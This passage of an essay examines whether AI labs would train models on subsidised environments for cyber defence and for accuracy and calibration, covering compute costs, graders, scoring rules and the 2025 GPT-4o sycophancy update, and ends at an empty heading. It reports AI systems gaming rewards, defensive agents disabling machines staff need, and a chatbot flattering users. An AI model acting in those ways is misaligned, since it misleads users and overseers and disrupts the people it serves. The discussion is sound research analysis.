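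- One attempt uses 500,000 tokens, at $15 per million, which comes to $7.50.
- The model makes 64 attempts at each task, for $480.
- The lab uses the task in five training runs, for $2,400.

Erdil and colleagues used the price xAI charged customers for output from its Grok 4 model, because a lab that uses its chips for training gives up the chance to sell their output. The figure of 64 attempts comes from the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. The founders extrapolated the token count from the average for attempts at advanced tasks, about 100,000 tokens in their experience, assuming that the fivefold annual growth observed by Epoch AI would continue.

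If each attempt uses 100,000 tokens, the same arithmetic gives $480 a task, the essay's unrounded estimate for August 2025. That is enough to reverse the example's outcome, as the table shows with the lab's expected revenue held at $1.0 million and the cost of building the tasks at $0.5 million.

| Computing per task | Lab's cost if it buys the tasks | Lab's cost if the tasks are free | Lab's decision |
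|---|---|---|---|
| $480 | $0.74 million | $0.24 million | Buys them |
| $1,500 | $1.25 million | $0.75 million | Uses them only if free |
| $2,400 | $1.7 million | $1.2 million | Declines even if free |

A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gave a lower estimate of $10 to $1,000 for the computing for a difficult software task, though one reader thought this was too low by a factor of 10 or 100. Most of the gap between that estimate and Mechanize's comes from the cost of a single attempt, which the post put at 10 cents to $1. Labs may train on many short tasks, and the price customers pay includes a markup over what computing costs the lab. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, from February 2026, says there is little data on how this kind of training scales, and that labs have probably become much more efficient at it. There seems to be no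 public measurement of what a frontier lab spent per task in 2026.

Uncertainty about the cost of computing affects premises 3 and 5 in opposite ways. If computing costs only $10 a task, a lab in the example needs to keep just over 2.5% of the benefit to buy the environment itself, so fewer environments go without a buyer. But the lab would use a free environment for almost any revenue, so donated environments are more useful. If computing is expensive, more environments go without a buyer, and donated ones are more likely to go unused if the donor pays only for building them.

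Expensive computing also makes quality more important. Erdil and colleagues argue that it makes little sense to spend $2,400 on training with a task that cost $100 to build, and they predicted that labs would soon pay a few thousand dollars a task. They had an interest in this conclusion, since their company sells elaborate tasks and the essay ends with a job advertisement. But the reasoning also applies to donated tasks, because a lab still needs staff time to check a free environment and computing to train on it, and a bad one wastes both. One lab researcher told Barber and Denain that there was already a "large amount of useless bad environments" built on carelessly made copies of websites.

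### Missing graders as a rival explanation

This argument assumes that someone could build the environment if there were money for it. The rival explanation is that labs avoid tasks they cannot score, regardless of who would benefit. A task may lack a buyer, a way to score it, both, or neither, which gives four cases.

| | Reliable grader | No reliable grader |
|---|---|---|
| **Paying buyer** | Building a pivot table from a company's sales records | Choosing a software design that will be easy to maintain for years |
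| **No paying buyer** | Repairing a known flaw in software that volunteers maintain | Judging whether a news report misleads its readers |

The two explanations differ only in their predictions for the top right and bottom left cells of this table. If revenue determines what labs work on, we would expect them to work hard on maintainable software and neglect the volunteers' code, and if grading determines it, we would expect the reverse.

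The labs' bulk purchases of maths tasks are one sign that grading matters. IFP identifies three of the best predictors of where AI will succeed first, none of which concerns who pays: how easily results can be checked, how easily people can put a field's knowledge into a form that models can process, and how quickly they can deploy the results.

Somebody has to build the graders, and one founder told Barber and Denain that making one robust against reward hacking takes "many many iterations." Labs and vendors will put in that work where they expect a return. In software, the clearest case, labs have kept buying coding environments even though passing a set of tests is a poor measure of good engineering, as one researcher pointed out to Barber and Denain. Mechanize describes its potential market as the roughly $18 trillion a year that American workers earn. Much of what those workers do is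 hard to score, so the company is in effect betting that enough money will produce the graders.

Labs can also train models on tasks that have no reliable grader. Barber and Denain report that labs train models to imitate good examples, which is more practical where good examples are easy to produce but a reliable grader is hard to get. So if labs buy many recordings of lawyers and consultants, whose work is hard to score, but few of fact-checkers or people who investigate cyberattacks on schools, the difficulty of grading cannot fully explain the difference.

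Another test would compare tasks that use the same grader but serve different customers. Detecting an intruder on a bank's network is much like detecting one on a school's, and a builder can score both by planting an intruder and checking whether the model finds it. If vendors sold many environments simulating bank networks and none simulating school networks, revenue would be the more likely cause. The comparison is imperfect because a lab might reasonably expect practice on bank networks to help with school networks and see no need for both.

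We could learn more by watching what labs do after researchers publish a robust way to grade a protective task. If labs then start training on the task without a subsidy, that would suggest they had lacked a grader. If they ignore it until a customer appears, the obstacle was more likely money. This test depends on labs disclosing what they train on.

A funder could find out more directly by offering several labs a small, free set of protective tasks with well-tested graders, then asking whether they used the tasks and, if not, why. A lab might decline because of the computing cost, for example, or because it didn't trust the scores. At $1,000 a task, a 50-task trial would cost about $50,000 to build, a tenth of the cost of the full set in the example.

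## Defending organisations that cannot pay

Many organisations that are easy to attack have little money for security. Others spend heavily on it, and labs are keen to sell to them. Subsidised environments therefore make sense only for defensive skills that labs don't already have a reason to train for those richer customers.

### Who is short of money

Volunteer software projects are a clear example of organisations that cannot pay for their own defence. The PHP Foundation supports PHP, an open-source programming language (anybody may use and change its code) that may run up to 70% of the world's websites. In October 2026 the foundation had one full-time employee and 14 contractors, most of them part-time, according to Reuters' *PHP Foundation ‘under-funded’ with only 1 full-time staff member, director says*. Its board members are unpaid, and its money comes from donations and grants. The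 project was getting nearly twice as many proposed code changes as a year earlier, but the number of contributors had not grown to match.

Small water utilities are also short of help. The Water Watch Center, an American group, began offering them free cybersecurity help in August 2026, after cyberattacks linked to Iran. *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help* (Teale, 2026) reports that more than 100 water systems had contacted the group by late November. *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help* (Geller, 2026) describes rural utilities as among the country's most vulnerable operators of critical infrastructure. The requests are a sign of demand for free help, but they don't show how much any utility spends.

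*Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) explains why such organisations fall behind on security. Hospitals, utilities and port authorities have underinvested in it for years, and they compete for specialists with banks that pay more. They got by partly because skilled attackers were scarce, but that may change as AI makes attacks cheaper. Security vendors have little reason to design products for such a small, fragmented market. More money would help only slowly, because it can take years to train the specialists a hospital would want to hire.

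### Five kinds of defensive work

Defence includes several kinds of work, which differ in how easily a builder can grade them and in who will pay.

| Work | What a grader can check | Likely payers |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and patching flaws in code | Whether the flaw is gone and the program still works | Software companies and their large customers |
| Hardening, or choosing safer settings | Whether the settings are safe and staff can still do their jobs | Most organisations with a security team |
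| Spotting intrusions | How many planted intrusions the model finds, and how many false alarms it raises | Banks, large companies, governments |
| Responding to incidents | Whether the intruder loses access, and how much ordinary work stops | The same organisations |
| Keeping old industrial equipment safe | Whether simulated equipment stays within safe limits | Large manufacturers and energy companies |

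Hardening tasks look the easiest to grade, because a program can compare the system's settings with a checklist. But a model could pass that check by locking everyone out, so the grader also has to test whether, for example, a nurse can still open a patient's record. In intrusion tasks, the builder knows what happened because they planted the intrusion.

Disconnecting a machine during an incident may stop an intruder, but it also stops whoever was using the machine, and someone has to decide how much each outcome counts. The same action deserves different scores in different organisations, because a bank might accept an hour without its email while a hospital might not accept ten minutes without its drug records.

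An environment for industrial equipment must also imitate a physical process. *NetForge RL* (Jankowski, 2026) describes a simulator of office and industrial networks that scores a defending agent's actions. In the ransomware scenario, the agent gains 5 points for isolating a compromised machine and loses 2 for isolating a clean one. In the industrial scenarios, it loses 10,000 if an attacker destroys a controller, a small computer that runs machinery. A single author built the simulator, and a fast, simplified version runs on a laptop, so a basic environment of this kind need not be expensive. But Jankowski leaves full training of defenders to future work and doesn't show that an agent trained in the simulator could protect a real plant.

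Most of this work leaves results that a program can check, so a lack of graders is a weaker explanation for missing environments here than it is for tasks like judging news reports. Making the simulated network resemble a real one is harder than grading the results.

### What is wrong with existing environments

Twenty-five specialists from universities, industry and government met online in November 2025 to discuss environments for autonomous cyber defence. Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026) report the group's conclusions in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*. They work at the Alan Turing Institute in London, Microsoft, America's National Security Agency and several universities. The discussion was confidential and the paper doesn't attribute views to individuals, so readers can't tell how many participants shared each criticism.

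In a typical environment of this kind, an agent defends simulated machines against an attacker with a fixed strategy. The agent receives a short string of numbers, perhaps one digit per machine showing whether a break-in has been detected, and chooses from actions such as scanning or restoring a machine. It might lose 2 points for a compromised machine, lose 1 for restoring a machine and gain 0.1 for doing nothing.

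The workshop found several faults with this design.

- An agent that trains against one predictable attacker may fail against any other.
- Without realistic simulated staff, an agent can learn to protect the network by disrupting ordinary work.
- Some environments tell the agent outright which machines an attacker controls, which no real monitoring system can do reliably. Others give it less information than a human operator would have.
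- Attacker and defender often take turns, whereas in a real network they act at the same time and their actions take anything from seconds to many minutes.
- Episodes usually end after a fixed number of steps, although a real intruder may wait in a network for months.

Hicks and colleagues recommend starting with a precise description of one network and its users, building the smallest version that keeps the essential problem, and checking its behaviour against real software before adding detail. The agent should get its information from the kinds of logs and alerts that defenders have. Attackers should vary and adapt, and language models could play some of them. Experimenters should repeat the training several times, then check which machines the attacker reached and how the agent responded, because a high average reward may only be a sign of reward hacking.

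Hicks and colleagues expect that any precisely defined defence problem will need a heavily customised environment. If so, a lab can't turn a simulated bank into a simulated hospital with only minor changes, and subsidies would have to cover the extra work if nobody else pays for it. Hicks and colleagues build such environments for a living and may benefit from this view, but their experience supports it. Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, sponsored four simulators, and moving an agent from one of them to a real system had some success but took a lot of engineering.

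The workshop dealt mainly with small neural networks trained from scratch inside one simulator. A language model can read ordinary logs and type commands, so the complaints about strings of numbers and short lists of actions should matter less for frontier labs. But unrealistic simulated attackers and staff would mislead a language model just as much.

### Two experiments with trained defenders

*Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) compared several ways of scoring a defending agent, training agents 25 times under each and testing every resulting agent for 1,000 episodes. In simulated networks of 2 to 50 machines, the best scoring rule was among the simplest. It gave the agent a point whenever the attacker held no machines and took one away whenever the attacker held all of them. On average, agents trained this way lost fewer machines than agents that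 were penalised for every compromised machine, with or without further penalties for costly actions. Simple scoring could also produce agents that used costly actions sparingly, even though the score did not penalise those actions. But agents that only lost a point when the attacker held every machine, and never gained one, did worst, so a simple reward works only if the agent receives it often enough to learn from it.

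They also found that the usual graders, which check the network only at the end of each step, can miss break-ins. If an attacker takes over a machine and the agent cleans it within the same step, the grader records no break-in. An agent that repeatedly cleans up after intrusions can therefore score the same as one that prevents them, even though on a hospital network the repeated intrusions might let an attacker copy patient records each time. Bates and colleagues instead counted the largest number of compromised machines at any point in the step.

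*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) used a more realistic setting. The network had 37 virtual machines, with software that imitated staff exchanging emails and opening files. An automated attacker had two hours. The defender could shut down a machine, cut it off from other parts of the network, or wait. The score added up the damage from machines the attacker controlled and the disruption from machines the defender had taken out of service.

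The experimenters trained two agents in a simulator, one with perfect alerts and the other with a 1% rate of false and missed alerts, then moved both to the full network without retraining. For comparison, they tested a fixed rule that responded to every alert, a defender that did nothing, and five people experienced in reading logs. The automated defenders played 134 episodes in all. The table gives the average cost per episode (lower is better) with simulated staff at work.

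| Defender | Attacker that explores widely | Attacker on a direct route to one target |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 10,875 | 2,883 |
| Fixed rule | 12,157 | 9,525 |
| Agent trained with perfect alerts | 14,270 | 13,205 |
| Agent trained with imperfect alerts | 8,597 | 5,812 |
| People | 2,875 | 2,956 |

Training with imperfect alerts cut the agent's cost by 40% against one attacker and 56% against the other. This supports premise 1, that the available environments help determine what a model becomes good at, because the two agents differed only in the alerts they trained on. The gain against the exploring attacker is less certain, since that agent's results varied widely between episodes.

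The people did far better than either agent against the exploring attacker, mainly because they recognised false alarms. The agents kept disabling machines that staff were using for their normal work. Against the direct attacker, which took over few valuable machines, doing nothing gave a better result than using any of the automated defenders. Nyberg and colleagues call their approach "far from being practical" for a real organisation. Only five people took part, and neither experiment tested a frontier language model, which might handle false alarms much better.

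### Security customers who can pay

Labs already have a commercial reason to train models to repair software. Bugcrowd (2026) announced in May that it was selling hundreds of thousands of environments for finding, exploiting and fixing flaws, and that "leading LLM providers" were already using them. The company doesn't name these customers or say what share of the tasks reward a fix, and it has an incentive to exaggerate demand. If its figures are roughly right, though, a charity that paid for a few hundred more repair tasks would add almost nothing.

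Bugcrowd built all these environments from flaws in open-source software, much of which comes from projects with no money. Practice on these flaws also prepares a model to help companies with their own code, and companies pay for that help. The purchases therefore can't show whether labs would train on software repair, a gradable task, if nobody paid for the result. They do show that software repair isn't short of environments.

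Nobody seems to have published a count of offensive and defensive benchmarks. In May, Anthropic said it had supported two new benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which both measure a model's ability to exploit flaws. PatchBench, CVE-Factory and CyberGym-E2E all grade repairs, so at least one defensive skill has several tests. These examples are too few to show whether offensive benchmarks outnumber defensive ones.

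Labs have also given security help away. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave early access to its Claude Mythos Preview model to companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. On its *Project Glasswing* page, Anthropic promises up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations. According to the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*, the donations went to three open-source organisations, with $2.5 million for Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF and $1.5 million for the Apache Software Foundation. Anthropic attributes the model's skill in security to its general ability to understand and change code, which, if true, further weakens the case for special repair environments.

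By January 2026, Anthropic had promised the Python Software Foundation $1.5 million over two years, with an emphasis on security (Willison, 2026). In August it set aside another $35 million in credits for people securing open-source software, according to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI gives approved defenders access to more capable security models. It also worked with Cisco to release Shirudo, a free tool that temporarily protects running Linux systems while their owners prepare a patch (Help Net Security, *Hottest cybersecurity open-source tools of the month*, 2026).

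Most of the money Anthropic has promised is in credits, which pay for a model's work but not for a maintainer's time. Early results from Glasswing suggest that maintainers' time was scarcer. Anthropic's May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), estimated that the company had told open-source maintainers about 530 serious flaws, of which they had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Business customers using another Anthropic model patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because their own staff were fixing their own code.

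The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference. The 2,100 flaws were not necessarily serious, many maintainers were still early in the usual 90-day period for fixing them, and Anthropic thought it had missed some patches. But Anthropic still concluded that people could not verify, report and fix flaws as fast as the model found them.

Better training could still save some of that time. Even the best agents in Shen and colleagues' tests often produced patches that failed full grading, so a maintainer has to check each one carefully. If almost all patches were right, checking would take less work. Paying customers want that improvement in skill too, so labs will probably pursue it without a subsidy.

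### The PHP flaws of October 2026

These figures support an objection to the whole argument. Once a lab has trained a model to patch software, the same skill can serve rich and poor users, and a single repair to a shared program can protect everyone who installs it. On this view, poor organisations lack access to models, staff to supervise them and help installing fixes, and a new training environment would supply none of these.

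According to Protos' *Remotely exploitable PHP bug found on 70% of world’s websites*, researchers at the security company Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find two serious flaws in PHP in August 2026, during an audit that OpenAI paid for under its Patch the Planet programme. PHP is free software, and its own small team had not found the flaws, which are known together as PHP2Shell. The PHP Foundation released fixes on 21 October.

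Those repairs covered only PHP 8.2 and later. Protos estimated that this left out over a third of PHP websites, while Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* put the share of installations running unsupported versions at nearly 73%. Other programmers adapted the repairs for many older versions, but owners still had to install them. Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026) reports that after about a week, the internet-scanning company Censys counted 11.2 million PHP services with a repaired version and 32.5 million with a vulnerable one. More than 60 million others did not reveal their version. Upgrades ran at about 4.3 million a day for the first two days after the release, then dropped sharply. The count of vulnerable services is somewhat too high, because Linux distributors often repair an old version without changing its number.

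*PHP2Shell očima CTO Webglobe*, published by the Czech trade site Lupa.cz, gives a hosting company's account of the work. Matúš Kosa, Webglobe's technical chief, said the repair was not technically hard, but getting it onto 1,200 servers quickly was. His team updated the supported versions in about three hours. Most of the older versions followed that evening, with repairs that an outside programmer had prepared. The oldest had no prepared repairs, so the team wrote its own and was still installing them the next day.

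The delay seems to have done less harm than many people feared. About three weeks after the release, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reported millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins, and some experts thought the threat was overblown. PHP2Shell is therefore good evidence that installation is slow, but not that slow installation always leads to disaster.

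The objection fits this case well, with two qualifications. First, installation was not the only bottleneck. Someone had identified the underlying weakness in 2024, and Tom's Hardware reports that work on repairing it stopped and restarted over many months, probably for lack of money. A model that was better at repairs might have helped, but so would money to pay another person to work on them.

Second, a model could learn some of the work that looks like delivery. One example is adapting a repair to a software version that its makers have abandoned, which a grader can score like any other patch. Another is moving a neglected website to a supported version without breaking it. A third is finding out whether a server is safe, which a security executive quoted by ITPro called the hardest part for many teams because version numbers were unreliable. An agent that did all this dependably would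 do some of the work that poor organisations lack the staff for. Hosting companies have a reason to pay for such an agent, but only for the servers they run.

### Which tasks still lack a skill

A useful test for each kind of work is how much would change if models became perfect at it tomorrow but nobody received more money or staff. If little would change, the problem is delivery rather than model capability.

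The objection is strongest for repairs to widely used code and for settings in common products. A school and a law firm may use the same email service, so a model that can secure the law firm's email can also secure the school's. But the school would still need someone to connect the model, approve its changes and help teachers who can no longer log in, however much the model was trained on email settings.

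It holds only partly for spotting intrusions. Ordinary office computers produce similar alerts everywhere, but organisations differ in how many of those alerts they collect. All but one of the machines in Nyberg and colleagues' network sent events to a central monitoring system, which had 586 detection rules in addition to its standard set. A small utility is unlikely to have anything similar. A model that has practised only with complete logs may do badly when most of them are missing, and large companies have little reason to pay for practice under those conditions. A builder could cheaply create a suitable environment by deleting most of the logs from an existing commercial one.

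The objection is weakest where the right action depends on unusual equipment and on which systems the organisation can't switch off. A hospital may have scanners that run outdated software because only the manufacturer can change it, and a water utility may rely on controllers that nobody can restart without interrupting supply. These conditions are not limited to poor organisations, since large hospital groups, factories and energy companies have old equipment too. Unlike those larger organisations, though, small operators lack a specialist who can step in when the model's confidence is low.

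Ee and Kraprayoon report that ARPA-H, an American government agency for health research, is spending more than $40 million on tools that find and patch flaws in hospital systems, and that one of its teams is building simulated copies of whole hospitals for testing. The spending suggests that the agency didn't expect the market to provide such tools on its own. A charity thinking of paying for hospital environments should first ask whether it could adapt the simulated hospitals for training. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest similar projects for water utilities, ports and electricity grids.

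Companies that deliver security tools and repairs tend to serve organisations that already buy security. IBM's *Lightwell* offers tested repairs for open-source software by annual subscription, with a fuller service for selected operators of critical infrastructure. Anthropic is working with security firms to build its Mythos 5 model into products that hospitals and utilities already use. This could reach many of these organisations quickly, but it won't help those without such a product. Ee and Kraprayoon propose that governments pay for engineers to work inside these organisations, because a hospital needs people who can supervise a new tool and fit it into existing systems without interrupting care.

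A funder must therefore choose between paying for environments and paying for engineers. The $500,000 needed to build the 500 hospital tasks in the earlier example might instead pay a few engineers for a year. The engineers would help a small number of hospitals immediately. The tasks could help every hospital that uses the resulting model, but only if a lab trains on them and the hospitals have someone to operate the model.

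A trial could show whether a new environment or more engineers would help these organisations most. The funder would place a current frontier model and an experienced engineer in a few small hospitals and water utilities for several weeks, and have the engineer record every failure. If the model misread alerts from old equipment even with good access and supervision, those failures would supply tasks for a new environment. If it did the work well until the engineer left, the money would be better spent on engineers.

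## Accuracy, calibration and sound judgement

Epistemic quality means how well a model's statements match the facts, and how well its stated confidence matches how often it is right. A program can check the results of most defensive work, such as whether a flaw was repaired or a planted intruder was found. But tasks that exercise judgement often produce only a statement, and the grader needs a way to tell whether it was right.

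Builders can turn several parts of accuracy, calibration and judgement into tasks. In a forecasting task, the model gives the probability of an event and the grader compares it with what happened. In a confidence task, the model answers a question and states how sure it is. Claim-checking tasks need claims that experts have already settled. To train a model to find the weak step in an argument, a builder can plant an error in a sound argument, though planted errors may be easier to spot than accidental ones. In a disagreement task, a simulated user insists on a wrong answer and the grader checks whether the model gives in. Some of the simulated users need to be right, or the model will learn never to change its answer.

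### How a scoring rule rewards honest forecasts

A grader that only marks answers right or wrong gives a lucky guess the same reward as a well-founded answer. A proper scoring rule is a formula under which forecasters get the best average score by reporting the probability they actually believe. The most common one uses the Brier score, the squared gap between forecast and outcome. Let p be the stated probability of an event, and let y be 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. The reward is

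1 − (p − y)²

A forecast of 0.8 earns 0.96 if the event happens and 0.36 if it does not. Now suppose the forecaster believes the probability is q. The expected reward is q times 1 − (1 − p)², plus (1 − q) times 1 − p², which simplifies to

1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)²

The term q(1 − q) reflects the uncertainty of the event and does not depend on what the forecaster reports. The last term is zero when p = q and penalizes any other report.

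The squaring is essential. The table compares this rule with one that subtracts the unsquared gap between p and y, for a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7.

| Stated probability | Expected reward, squared gap | Expected reward, plain gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Under the plain gap, the forecaster does best by claiming certainty. A builder who chose that rule would train a model to exaggerate.

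Forecasts are calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Calibration alone shows little skill, since someone who knows only how often such events happen can be well calibrated by giving that frequency as every forecast. The Brier score also measures how well forecasts distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) adapted the rule to questions with many possible answers. The model gives an answer and a confidence p, and receives a reward of 1 − (1 − p)² if the answer is right and −p² if it is wrong. With honest confidence, the expected reward is p², so an answer with a 60% chance of being right receives 0.36 on average and one with a 40% chance receives 0.16. The model therefore maximises its expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its confidence honestly. Without the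 one point that the formula includes for being right, a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with zero confidence.

### What training on confidence achieved

Damani and colleagues trained a small open model on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some or all of the necessary paragraphs from many questions, so that the model often had good reason to be unsure. They measured calibration error by grouping answers by stated confidence and averaging the gap between each group's confidence and its share of correct answers.

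Ordinary right-or-wrong training produced 63.0% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.37. With the new reward, accuracy was 62.1% and the error was 0.03. On six other sets of questions, the untrained model had a calibration error of 0.40, which ordinary training raised to 0.46 and the new reward lowered to 0.21.

The result both supports and weakens the case for subsidy. The usual way of training models to reason seems to damage their calibration, so labs have a problem to fix. But any task with a checkable answer can also train calibration if the model must state its confidence as a number. Labs already have many such tasks, so a charity that paid for more would be buying something labs could make themselves by changing the reward formula.

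### Training on questions about the future

Forecasting needs new material. Waiting for new events to happen would be too slow, so builders use events that happened after a model's training text ends. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) had one language model write questions from about 248,000 news articles and another discard the bad ones. A typical question asks who will be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by a certain date. About 52,000 of some 745,000 candidate questions survived. More than 40% of the questions chosen at one stage contained the answer, and training on the unfiltered set made the model worse.

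Chandak and colleagues compared three rewards. With the one Damani and colleagues used, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of samples. It had little incentive to guess, because a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.0025 on average, compared with zero for "Unknown". Chandak and colleagues added another full point for a right answer, which raises the guess's expected reward to 0.0525, and the model still does best by reporting its true confidence. "Unknown" fell to about 4% of samples.

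On 302 later questions from news outlets that had supplied none of the training data, the trained 8-billion-parameter model got a better Brier score than an open model about 15 times its size.

In *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, published by Thinking Machines in March 2026, the forecasting company Mantic describes training a larger open model on about 10,000 yes-or-no questions. On a scale where answering 50% every time scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general models. A baseline that always predicts the rate at which similar questions resolved "yes" in the previous tournament scores 22.3. Some of the improvement could be hindsight, because the training questions run to December 2025 and the test questions come from a tournament held in the second quarter of that year.

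*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by testing only on later events. It trained a model to search dated news and then forecast, using 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket. The model made several forecasts for each event, on different dates before the outcome. On 230 events from March to May 2026, the share of forecasts that gave the right outcome the highest probability rose from 41.6% to 50.5%. The Brier score, here a loss summed over all possible outcomes, fell from 0.731 to 0.626. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much stronger model to start with, scored 0.624. Most of the improvement came from turning evidence into better probabilities, and a smaller part came from finding better articles.

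The market's traders still did better than the trained model. On (geometric) average, the model assigned the correct outcome about two-thirds of the probability that the market did.

Ye and colleagues also found that the training algorithm can undermine a sound grader. The standard version of GRPO divides each attempt's advantage over its group by the spread of rewards in that group. For example, an event might have a true probability of 10%, with a group of forecasts between 5% and 15%. The rewards differ about nine times as much if the event happens as they do if it doesn't. These larger differences stop the forecasts from sinking too low, and dividing by the spread removes them. By Ye and colleagues' formula, the update then pulls the forecasts towards roughly 1%. In their experiments, this step made forecasts overconfident but hardly changed which outcome the model thought most likely,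 so a lab that checked only accuracy would not notice the problem. A donated forecasting environment might therefore need instructions for the training algorithm as well as a grader.

### Judgements that are still hard to score

These methods need an outcome that arrives soon and that nobody disputes. A question about 2040 has no such outcome yet, and recent events can't stand in for it. Checking forecasts against each other is a partial substitute. For example, an event can't be less likely to happen by 2028 than by 2027. Forecasts that pass such checks can still be wrong. Chandak and colleagues' training improved this kind of consistency on questions running up to 2028, by 44% on one measure and 19% on another.

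Even ordinary news is hard to turn into questions. About 60% of Chandak and colleagues' candidate questions failed the first check, most often because the article did not give an unambiguous answer. They kept only questions with short answers, such as names and places, and left out long written forecasts because it is unclear how to grade them. This filter would exclude questions such as whether a minister misled parliament or whether a famine had mainly political causes. A builder could have a panel of experts judge such questions instead, but the model would then learn to predict the panel's judgements, including any that reflect a shared prejudice.

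Advice is even harder to check, because nobody sees how the other choice would have turned out. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) used a published test that partly avoids this problem. A model receives two accounts of the same quarrel, one from each side, and judges who was in the wrong in each. A commercial model with no special instructions cleared both narrators in about 25% of 1,591 quarrels. This is a rough check, because sometimes neither person is to blame, and a model could pass it and still give foolish advice.

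What companies do have in abundance is users' opinions of the advice. These are cheap to collect and easy to turn into a reward.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, flattering users, endorsing their doubts and encouraging impulsive decisions. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

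OpenAI's automatic tests of the model gave good results, and so did a trial on a small share of users. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. The company had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it relied on the users' positive response despite the testers' concerns.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Users in the trial preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back daily. OpenAI then returned to a March version, which its chief executive also considered too flattering, because an earlier one would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. Anthropic, a competitor, had built a test for sycophancy in 2022, so the reason OpenAI had none in place can't be that no such test existed.

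Later experiments suggest that the users in the trial were fairly typical. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked to an agreeable, a neutral and a challenging assistant, all given the same instructions on tone. When asked which they would most want to continue with, 54.6% chose the agreeable one. They tended to say it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging one more often said it gave the most objective advice.

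Naveed and Fain gave one model different written instructions. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the model ended up right 59.6% of the time by default and 81.9% of the time when instructed to put accuracy before agreement. In separate conversations about policy, people rated their satisfaction with the accuracy-first version at 3.76 out of 5, against 4.41 for the default. Those conversations concerned opinions, such as whether a four-day week should be standard, so the ratings do not show that people prefer false answers. The lower ratings could also be a reaction to the model's manner. The gain of 22 percentage points in accuracy from an instruction alone suggests that the model already had much of the skill but did not use it by default.

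Flattery has limited commercial value. Naveed and Fain's most sycophantic version got no better ratings than the default, and OpenAI's most vocal users hated the April update. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who noticed the flattery and began using chatbots only for practical tasks. OpenAI added tests for sycophancy, and its next main model, GPT-5, was less validating.

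The commercial pressure continued, however. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and shared a link to a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, some users protested, partly because they found its successor cold, though Fortune (2026) reported that only 0.1% of users still used the old model every day.

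This problem is different from a shortage of customers. In the earlier model of a lab's decision, s was the share of an environment's benefit that the lab could turn into revenue. If franker answers drive users away, s is negative, and the lab would lose money by training on the environment even if the tasks and computing were free. A larger supply of tasks on disagreeing with users would not counteract this incentive, but public embarrassment, lawsuits and the company's own principles can, as they seem to have done with GPT-5.

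### Who pays for good forecasts

Other customers lose money when a model tells them what they want to hear. An insurer that underestimates the chance of a flood charges too little, and a trader with overconfident forecasts bets too much. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a model with the Brier score and then tested its forecasts in simulated trading on Polymarket. The company Mantic builds forecasting systems, and another company, Lightning Rod, promotes a method of training on past events. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) mentions a vendor, TypeSafe, that trains a model for calibrated decisions using an unpublished method.

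Ordinary business customers also want fewer false statements. Users lose time when a programming assistant wrongly reports that its code works, and they know where to look for errors when it indicates which parts of the code are uncertain. Labs therefore have a commercial reason to improve accuracy and calibration in work that people check.

The market for forecasts is still young. Mantic wrote that, to its knowledge, the general models behind the best forecasting systems had not been trained specifically to forecast, even though a grader for short-term questions was available. Labs may have thought the market too small, or expected general progress to improve forecasting. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that Chandak and colleagues' model has not been tested with real money or in tournaments against experts. Mantic matched the frontier models by training an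 open model on a rented service, so a funder who wants better forecasts may not need to persuade a frontier lab.

Paid demand also produces some public benefit. Anyone can read a prediction market's prices, so traders' research informs people who never trade. But that research covers the subjects traders like. Chandak and colleagues point out that Polymarket leans towards cryptocurrency prices, Kalshi towards sport, and all the main platforms towards American politics. A health ministry in a small country will find few prices that help it decide which vaccines to order, and a model trained on market questions gets little practice at such decisions.

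### Tasks left without a buyer

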